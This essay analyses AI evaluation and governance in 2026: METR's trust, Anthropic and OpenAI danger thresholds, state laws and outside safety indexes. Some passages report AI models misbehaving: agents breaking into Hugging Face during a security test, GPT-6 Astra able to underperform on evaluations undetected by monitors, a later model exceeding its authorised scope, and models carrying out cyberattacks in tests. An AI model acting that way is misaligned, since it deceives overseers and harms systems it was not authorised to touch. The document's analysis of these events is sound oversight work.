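METR's wide ranges and public corrections might have made people trust it less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, using texts written like news articles on subjects including immigration and climate change. They expressed the uncertainty around a figure either in words or as a numerical range.

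Showing people a numerical range had only a minor effect on trust. Their existing opinions about a subject affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Those who saw a range trusted the number slightly less, but trusted its source just as much.

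Earlier studies had more mixed results. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which 25–49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it as a sign of the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a range confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

These findings suggest that METR risked little by publishing its ranges, but they apply imperfectly to METR. A range of 13 to 11,400 hours is so wide that a reader might reasonably conclude the test had failed. The experiments also measured reactions to news-style texts, whereas METR's followers see it revise the same chart repeatedly. A reader might also think METR is honest and still not want it to decide whether a model is safe. And many people who shared the chart probably never saw the ranges,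 so we can't infer from METR's popularity how they would have reacted.

### The chart or the access

METR was evaluating AI models before it had a time horizon metric, so the metric can't be why it started. Its staff left another AI safety non-profit to found it in 2023 to provide outside evaluations of leading models, and they built their own testing software that year. The time horizon chart, which made METR famous, came two years later.

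Much of METR's later work has had little to do with the chart. In August 2026 it published an investigation of an attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a security test. METR studied how the agents reasoned and worked together, which a time horizon doesn't measure. Redwood Research, an AI safety group with no comparably famous metric, also reported on the attack. This suggests access and technical skill mattered more than the chart, though the chart may have made METR a more obvious choice.

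In September Anthropic included a summary by METR (2026) in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5. METR had tested the model on five tasks, instead of its full time-horizon set, to judge how much the model would speed up AI research. Anthropic evidently considered METR's opinion worth publishing even without a time-horizon figure, the measure METR is best known for.

The clearest case of deference to METR came in November. After 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers, METR concluded that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's own contribution to research explained most of the increase. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

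Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that many readers still changed their forecasts. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez noted METR's admission that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Readers could not check the missing evidence, so they were deferring to METR itself and not just to a number. But they had other reasons to believe the conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI had been making similar claims, and METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so confirmation bias was unlikely.

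The time horizon may have helped METR gain that trust, since readers had seen METR correct its own mistakes earlier in the year. Nobody has tested this, for example by asking readers whether they would have believed the same redacted report from an unknown evaluator. Naam blamed Anthropic, not METR, for the redactions. But an outside group that depends on a company for access can judge only what the company shows it and publish only what the company allows.

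## Danger thresholds that AI developers set for themselves

METR can report a model's time horizon, but the large developers decide for themselves how capable a model may be before they have to hold it back. Each publishes a policy that names the dangers it takes most seriously, the level of ability at which each danger begins, and the protections it promises to have ready by then. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. The company that sets a threshold also builds and sells the model and decides whether the model has crossed that threshold.

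### How the two policies work

| | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Named dangers | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; new types; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves AI |
| Levels | One threshold for each danger | "High" and "Critical" for each danger |
| What follows | Specified protections, and public reports arguing that the remaining risk is justified | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
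| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the board |

Neither policy sets a test score that determines whether a model has reached a level. Anthropic planned to specify its tests in advance but dropped the plan in October 2024 because its best tests kept changing and fixed ones might miss new risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, states that the company still cannot say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The thresholds are written descriptions, and people decide whether the test results fit them.

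The companies also differ in which dangers they set thresholds for. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no level of hacking ability would by itself make a model cross one. OpenAI's original framework covered persuasion, which the company removed in April 2025.

### OpenAI rates Astra

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

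On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model OpenAI had called Critical.

Some of the evidence was straightforward measurement. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

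Those tests start from known flaws, whereas the first condition is about unknown ones. OpenAI therefore had experts lead assessments of Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. Testing can show whether such an attack works, but OpenAI then had to judge whether success against these targets meant that Astra could attack "many" systems, which systems counted as hardened, and how much help from the experts would count as human intervention.

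The rating did not prevent OpenAI from releasing Astra two days later, because the company had also judged its safeguards good enough. In tests where attackers tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI published no rule for what percentage would be enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. A high refusal rate therefore cannot establish on its own that safeguards are good enough, though this calculation does not estimate the real risk, because repeated attempts are related and OpenAI adds filters and monitoring.

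Other safeguards depended on knowing how the model behaves during testing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that when testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without the monitors noticing. Six days after the launch, the company updated its longer safety document, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to caution that an absence of failures in its alignment tests did not establish reliability in other settings. Hidden ability could keep a later model's rating below a threshold the model had actually crossed, though it could not have made Astra's own rating too high.

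The Critical rating led OpenAI to delay some training and limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own systems. OpenAI's acceptance of these setbacks is a reason to believe the rating, although the rating also advertised how powerful the model was.

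### Anthropic rates Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later in September and placed it at CB-1, the company's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not at CB-2, the higher one. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred or so leading specialists could use the model instead to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

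Measurement supports a CB-1 rating only indirectly. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either, because knowing about a virus is different from being able to produce one. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models existed by the time such studies finished. Given this uncertainty, it decided to apply the protections as a precaution.

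The CB-2 threshold leaves more to judgement. The decisive experiment would have one team try to develop a pandemic weapon with the model and another try without it, which nobody should do. Anthropic also suggests comparing the model with a world in which the best AI dates from 2023, but this comparison can't be tested directly either. Anthropic's leaders therefore have to decide from indirect evidence whether the model could replace a specialist, and the policy does not specify how much doubt they may accept.

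Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May, four months before it judged Opus 5.5. In a March 2025 version of the policy, the test was whether a model could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. It is now whether a model could stand in for a scarce expert. A model might speed up a state's programme considerably without replacing anyone on it, so in that respect the current threshold looks harder to reach. Anthropic said in May that it was revising the threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

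If Opus 5.5 had crossed the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and send policymakers proposals for detecting the threat early. The company recommends much more for the industry, including security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

### What governments built on them

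At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies were to set the thresholds with input from trusted outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate".

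SB 53, a California law passed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to follow it. If a developer makes an important change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement by a developer about its compliance. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, places similar duties on developers. EU rules also require safety frameworks.

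The companies' policies influenced AI rules in California, New York and the EU. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for those rules. Anthropic makes a similar claim for its own policy, though it has an interest in taking the credit.

It is unclear whether legislators accepted the companies' right to set thresholds. California's SB 53 defines the harm as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it leaves each company to decide what level of ability makes such harm likely. The law can punish a company for ignoring a strict threshold more easily than for setting a lax one and respecting it. SB 53 can be read as requiring companies to follow their own thresholds without implying that those thresholds are adequate.

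California's law lets a company use almost any threshold that it explains and follows, so in practice the law largely defers to the company. New York came closer to judging the thresholds itself. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever the developer's framework allowed. The governor negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's.

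Neither law gives Anthropic or OpenAI special standing for having written a framework first. A large developer that had never published a threshold gets the same freedom to choose one. This suggests that legislators were responding less to the quality of any particular policy than to the companies' control over the models and the information about them, which Grill calls infrastructure authority.

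The company that defines the threshold can also choose which document the law will enforce. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complaining that the framework was weaker than the policy and had no binding provisions on models used inside the company. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the policy without violating the framework, which is the document California can enforce.

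In 2026 Anthropic went further and drafted a federal bill. *Риск за $1 млрд. и животът на 50 души*, a Bulgarian account of a Politico report, says the bill would let the government act against a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale California had used. It would also override some state laws. Zvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. If so, some of them saw Anthropic as a useful source of legal standards. But the leaked draft drew strong criticism, and Cimino said the company would revise the part on state laws.

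### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. This meant Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge.

Anthropic gave several reasons for not keeping the pledge. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, which weakened its case for asking others to act, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the protections it expected to need at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security that could stop the most skilled state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could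 have kept the pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the best models. It now promises to delay a very capable model only if it has a clear lead and would lose little by waiting, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong protections, in which case it will match them. Neither promise applies in a close race with a reckless competitor. The old pledge would have set Anthropic back most in that situation, which is also where people worried about a race would have valued it most.

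OpenAI had given itself a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which did not allow exceptions for competition.

Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Calvin listed the change among reasons to doubt what the company stands for. Amodei replied with a list of costly decisions as counterevidence, including Anthropic's support for SB 53, its aggressive filtering of biological questions and its delay of a model called Mythos. Such decisions may show good intentions, but they cannot replace a pledge, which is useful because outsiders can rely on it without guessing at anyone's intentions.

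The new policy did add some checks. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission, must approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other companies are already creating. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it likes.

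February's rewrite followed several smaller changes. Anthropic's public record of them also lists its own lapses (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it narrowed the security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the dangers in question did not depend on such thefts. Both reasons are plausible, but each time Anthropic relaxed a requirement around the time it had trouble meeting it or first had to meet it.

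Anthropic has also changed its threshold for automated research. A model can cross it by doubling the rate of AI progress, which Anthropic defines as fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and efficiency each tripled in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year, not an 18-fold one. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady.

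METR's November estimate was that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled in a year. This does not prove that the company has crossed the threshold, because the threshold compares progress with the period before AI contributed much to the research. But the estimate makes the threshold's exact wording important, because once a model crosses it, Anthropic must let an outside reviewer examine any Risk Report from which it has removed important information.

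### The incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had not yet rated any model Critical, and Astra was not involved. The incident exposed a weakness in requiring the strongest precautions during development only at the Critical level, because a model below that level had done serious damage before its release. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring every training run or test in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of the company's safety rules and reported that the new monitoring required about 20% more computing.

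In August, Anthropic disclosed that a safeguard it had already promised, filters meant to block help with biological weapons, had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, adds that the company downgraded a verdict it had published in February. The filters are among the main protections that a CB-1 rating calls for, and a correct rating is of little use if they are switched off. The danger was probably smaller than the number of exchanges suggests, because the contractors were a more limited group than the public.

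In the same report, Anthropic raised from "very low" to "low" its assessment of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic cited incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during tests. These incidents had persuaded the company that its earlier assessment was too optimistic.

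The thresholds explain only some of the pauses that followed. When OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it stopped whatever internal work on the model did not meet its new security rules, in line with its framework. Its two-week halt to some training was instead a response to the attack on Hugging Face. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. That is a problem with the model's behaviour, not with the capabilities that the Critical level describes.

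Although Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it has slowed development by starting the first stage of training for new models six weeks later than planned. It will review the delay in January 2027. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA* reports that Amodei said the decision was not connected to any incident.

We have little direct evidence of how much confidence the public or officials had in the companies' levels before July, so it is hard to say how much of that confidence was lost. The companies' own conduct is more informative. OpenAI decided that its framework was not enough, and both companies were proposing rules for the whole industry by the end of the year. The pauses may have raised confidence in the people running the companies, since pausing cost money and no law required it. But anyone reassured by the pauses was trusting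 those people to stop when something looked wrong, which is different from trusting the published levels.

### Can a score show that a model is safe?

These policies assess a model's ability to do harm. Companies must also show that their protections work and that their models behave well, often with safety tests. In the 2024 study *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues, many of them at the Center for AI Safety, argued that such tests can make ordinary progress in ability look like progress in safety.

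They collected the scores of dozens of language models on common tests of ability and combined them into a single capabilities score, using a statistical method that finds the pattern explaining most of the differences between models. They then checked whether the models came in the same order on each safety test. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on a safety test. The squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the rank correlation is

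1 − (6 × 4) ÷ (5 × (25 − 1)) = 0.8

Ren and colleagues found correlations of roughly this size for well-known tests of ethics and truthfulness, so a company could raise its scores on them just by training a more capable model. The results also depended on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence is appropriate, followed ability very closely because it also rewards right answers. Another measure, which only compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, barely followed ability. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models looked less safe.

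Critics of this argument can reply that a safety benefit is still real when it comes from greater ability, since users are better off if a better model tells fewer falsehoods. The study objected to calling this safety research when companies would have made the improvement anyway. A low correlation does not show that a test measures safety, because random scores would have a correlation near zero too. The results describe models from 2024 and earlier, trained with the methods of that time.

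If people accepted the study, its authors would also gain some authority, because they would have a say in which tests count as safety tests. The Center for AI Safety has advised researchers to seek this kind of influence.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that people already knew about. For 79%, the main or only result was the share of cases the model passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. A fixed list of questions is likely to miss surprises such as the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of agents worked together.

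Yu and colleagues also show how similar scores can hide very different risks. They multiply the share of harmful requests a model answers by how often people make such requests. They used refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and a large collection of real conversations. Two of the results they print do not follow from their formula, so the last column here is recalculated from their data:

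| Type of request | Refused | Share of real requests | Answered, as a share of all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 in 91,000 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 1 in 15,000 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1 in 650 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 1 in 110 |

The model would answer sexual requests about 800 times as often as requests about self-harm, even though the refusal rates all look fairly high. This calculation holds only if real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test. It also leaves out how harmful each answer would be, and one useful answer about a biological weapon could do more harm than all the others combined.

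According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Altman and Brockman want industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before passing a limit. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

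Perplexity takes little computation and is hard to present as a measure of good behaviour, but it depends on how each company divides text into pieces. If one company's model has a perplexity of 4 on a passage of 100 pieces, a rival that splits the passage into 150 and predicts the whole equally well has a perplexity of about 2.5. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. Yu and colleagues warn that perplexity does not directly indicate how often a model will cause harm in use. Outsiders also cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, because they come from the company's internal code.

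### The case for leaving it to developers

Developers know their systems better than anyone. OpenAI learned within days of testing that Astra might be Critical, and no regulator could have known sooner without working inside the company. AI capabilities also change faster than laws. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February 2026. If a legislature had written the original thresholds into law, it would now be enforcing some that Anthropic considers mistaken.

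A published threshold also gives critics a commitment to hold the developer to. Zvi could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise because Anthropic had published the promise and kept the old versions online. The policy requires Anthropic to report important departures from the safeguards it has described, which may be why the public learned about the missing filters. A company with no policy could have kept quiet about both. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, this openness counts in the companies' favour, even when they disclose something unfavourable.

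But outsiders can check a change of wording much more easily than a rating. The Michael Dukakis Institute, an American think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that "Critical" was "OpenAI’s threshold, on OpenAI’s scale, assessed by OpenAI", and that nobody outside could compare it with another company's levels. Anthropic's safety goals have the same weakness. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company set itself the goal of finding ways past its own filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic then ran the comparison itself and marked the goal complete in October 2026, almost three months early.

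A developer's greater knowledge of its own system is a reason to consult the developer and a good reason to take its warnings seriously. It is a weaker reason to give the developer the final say over how much risk other people should bear. Anthropic accepts much of this point in its own policy, which recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

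## Report cards on AI companies by outside groups

Outside groups can grade AI companies without an invitation. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives nine developers letter grades for safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and other universities, scores 13 developers on how much they disclose. (A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses.) Like US News, neither group holds any office. Neither controls a leading model, so if companies and officials accept their ratings, infrastructure authority can't be the reason.

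### How the grading works

| | AI Safety Index | Foundation Model Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the indicators | The institute | The research team, with outside reviewers |
| Indicators | 37, in six domains | 100, in three domains |
| Evidence | Public documents, news reports, other groups' tests and a company survey | Companies' own reports, or public documents if a company sent none |
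| Who scores | Seven outside experts | Members of the research team |
| Weights | Experts weigh the indicators as they like; the six domains count equally | One point for each indicator |
| How companies can respond | By answering the survey before grading | By disputing draft scores |

The institute gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 and then sent it to the experts. Each expert gave letter grades in the domains they knew about. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domains. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the experts agreed or one harsh grader lowered a company's grade.

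The transparency index relies less on judgement. Each indicator is a question, such as whether the developer discloses how much energy it used to build the model, and the company gets one point or none. Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. Each company then had a week to start responding to its draft scores, and many sent emails or arranged meetings. The average score rose by 9.71 points, mostly because of these exchanges. This increase is almost a quarter of the final average of 40.69, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into dealing with the people who run it.

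Anthropic came first in the safety index with 2.66 points, a C+. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, Meta got a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. In the transparency index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score any company has received. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

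### What the weights decide

One of the safety index's six domains, Existential Safety, covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this domain, but includes it because prominent researchers consider it urgent. Someone who thinks the dangers of such AI are remote might leave it out.

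On the institute's scale, a C starts at 2.0 points, a C+ at 2.3, a B- at 2.7 and a B at 3.0. Anthropic's average of 2.66 means that its six domain scores add up to about 15.96. It got a D+ for Existential Safety, which is a score between 1.3 and 1.7. Without that domain, its average would be between

(15.96 − 1.7) ÷ 5 = 2.85 and (15.96 − 1.3) ÷ 5 = 2.93

which is a B-. The same calculation raises OpenAI from a C to a C+. Someone who thinks existential risk matters more than everything else might instead make it half the grade, and Anthropic would then fall to a C. It stays first either way, but the headline of eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) holds only if the domain stays in.

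Small scoring choices can also change ranks in the transparency index. Google beats Amazon by two points when all 100 questions count equally. The researchers also publish percentages for 15 of the larger topics, which contain 89 of the questions. Google and Amazon each earned 35 points on those questions, but averaging the 15 percentages puts Amazon ahead, 42% to 40%. Two of Google's extra points came from a topic with 12 questions, where each is worth about 8%, while Amazon gained several in topics with only four or five questions, where each is worth at least 20%. The reversal also depends on leaving out the four smallest topics, where Google did better.

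### Marked down for being open

The first transparency index appeared in October 2023, and critics responded the same month. Lambert and three others argued in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) that the index mostly measured how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, posted a revised version of the critique.

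The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a language model that a research collaboration had released for anyone to download. The index gave it 53 points, but the critics thought it deserved 85. They counted more than ten questions that did not apply to it. One was about what fraction of the model's applications belonged to each market sector, which nobody could know without monitoring the people who had downloaded it. The scorers had also not counted answers to other questions that were in the project's research paper.

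The critics also objected that releasing a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its training data earned only three points out of 100, although outsiders need both to check many of a developer's other claims. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48, including half of the points for methods and basic facts about the model, even though OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4.

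The index's creators replied that developers who release weights can earn points on six indicators. The critics found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six. The creators also said they would give points to a developer that stated it did not store or sell user data. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to deny in advance everything someone might later accuse them of.

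The complaint about questions that don't apply is convincing. The charge of bias against open models calls for more caution, because open developers still scored higher on average than closed ones, as the critics acknowledged. The critics also disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had.

The latest edition scores only companies, on the grounds that non-profit and academic developers work differently. This avoids an unfair comparison but removes the projects that best show how open a developer can be. Developers can now earn points by saying they lack some information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer, which said they knew little about how other companies used their models, scored 80% and 100% on usage data. The rule is fair to the companies, but few readers will guess that a developer can score 100% while lacking much of the information. Wan and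 colleagues attribute their revisions to experience with earlier editions, changes in AI and conversations with companies.

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, but the fall is hard to interpret because the 2025 edition replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reported that companies had become less transparent. Some of them had, since AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power and energy it used for training. But the new indicators were often stricter, and six of the 13 companies scored in 2025 had not sent reports, whereas all 14 scored in 2024 had.

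### Graded by a campaigner

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. One indicator in its report card is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Because the experts who grade the companies choose their own weights, outsiders can't calculate how much either indicator affected a grade.

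When the first edition appeared in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to a forum post titled *“Future of Life Institute” AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The American Bazaar, covering a later edition, quotes him complaining that American AI companies were "less regulated than restaurants" and were lobbying against binding safety standards. A company could reasonably see the index as part of a campaign for regulation.

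The institute's main safeguard is its panel of outside experts, whom it says it chose for their knowledge and lack of conflicts of interest. One of them, Stuart Russell, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. But another, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer criticised Anthropic's compliance framework, and the institute itself chose the questions and gathered the evidence. The institute acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds affect their judgements, and that it can't independently verify what companies tell it.

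Like the institute, Wan and colleagues have a policy aim, as they want governments to intervene where companies disclose too little. The two groups differ more in how easily an opponent can check their results. Anyone can look up whether a company publishes its terms of use, but it is much harder to settle whether its plan for controlling superintelligence deserves a D+ or a C, even though the institute publishes the evidence that the experts saw.

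The institute has changed its index too. It graded six companies in 2024 and nine in 2026. It now gives the experts a summary of Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies may follow draft laws and official standards while American companies publish voluntary promises. For the 2026 edition, the institute also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and asked companies about their financial ties to outside testers.

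### Attention and compliance

The safety index gets regular press coverage. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) called it a report card from a "watchdog", and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported the grades and the experts' criticisms. But journalists can repeat a grade because it makes a good story. eWEEK warned that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

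Companies have been harder to influence. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, between two editions of the index. The institute wants it to restore the pledge, and one expert wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet Anthropic's overall grade in the index was C+ both before and after the change.

Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. The number has not grown since the previous edition, when *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) described the participation of five companies as a win for transparency. Answering is weak evidence that a company accepts the institute's right to grade it, because refusing can lower its grade.

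The transparency index more plausibly changed what companies do. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that developers disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators while taking part, and concludes that the index "likely contributes" to greater transparency. In 2025 the index prompted some companies to describe for the first time how they protect their models from theft. But a company could disclose such information to avoid a bad score without thinking the researchers were entitled to give one.

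That pressure seems to have weakened. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached sent reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

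The researchers also write that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the EU AI Act's transparency rules and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act. This is their own account of their influence. Even if it is accurate, a government can adopt the index's questions without giving the researchers authority to judge companies' answers.

### The university and the experts

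Both indexes had respected names behind them from the start. VentureBeat began its report on the first transparency index with Stanford's name, and Lambert complained of a "huge media distribution push". *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2025), which describes that index, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal only in February 2025. By then the press had covered the results and the EU had passed its AI Act, so the early attention can't have depended on the journal's approval of the method.

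Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, later became one of 13 independent experts who wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. He had already co-written the 2021 Stanford report that introduced the term "foundation model", so his appointment doesn't show whether the index gave him authority or he was already an obvious choice.

Stanford's name doesn't explain well whether companies cooperate, because the number of reports they sent halved while the name stayed the same. Anthropic and Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey but sent Stanford no report. The survey had only 35 questions, so convenience may have mattered more than prestige.

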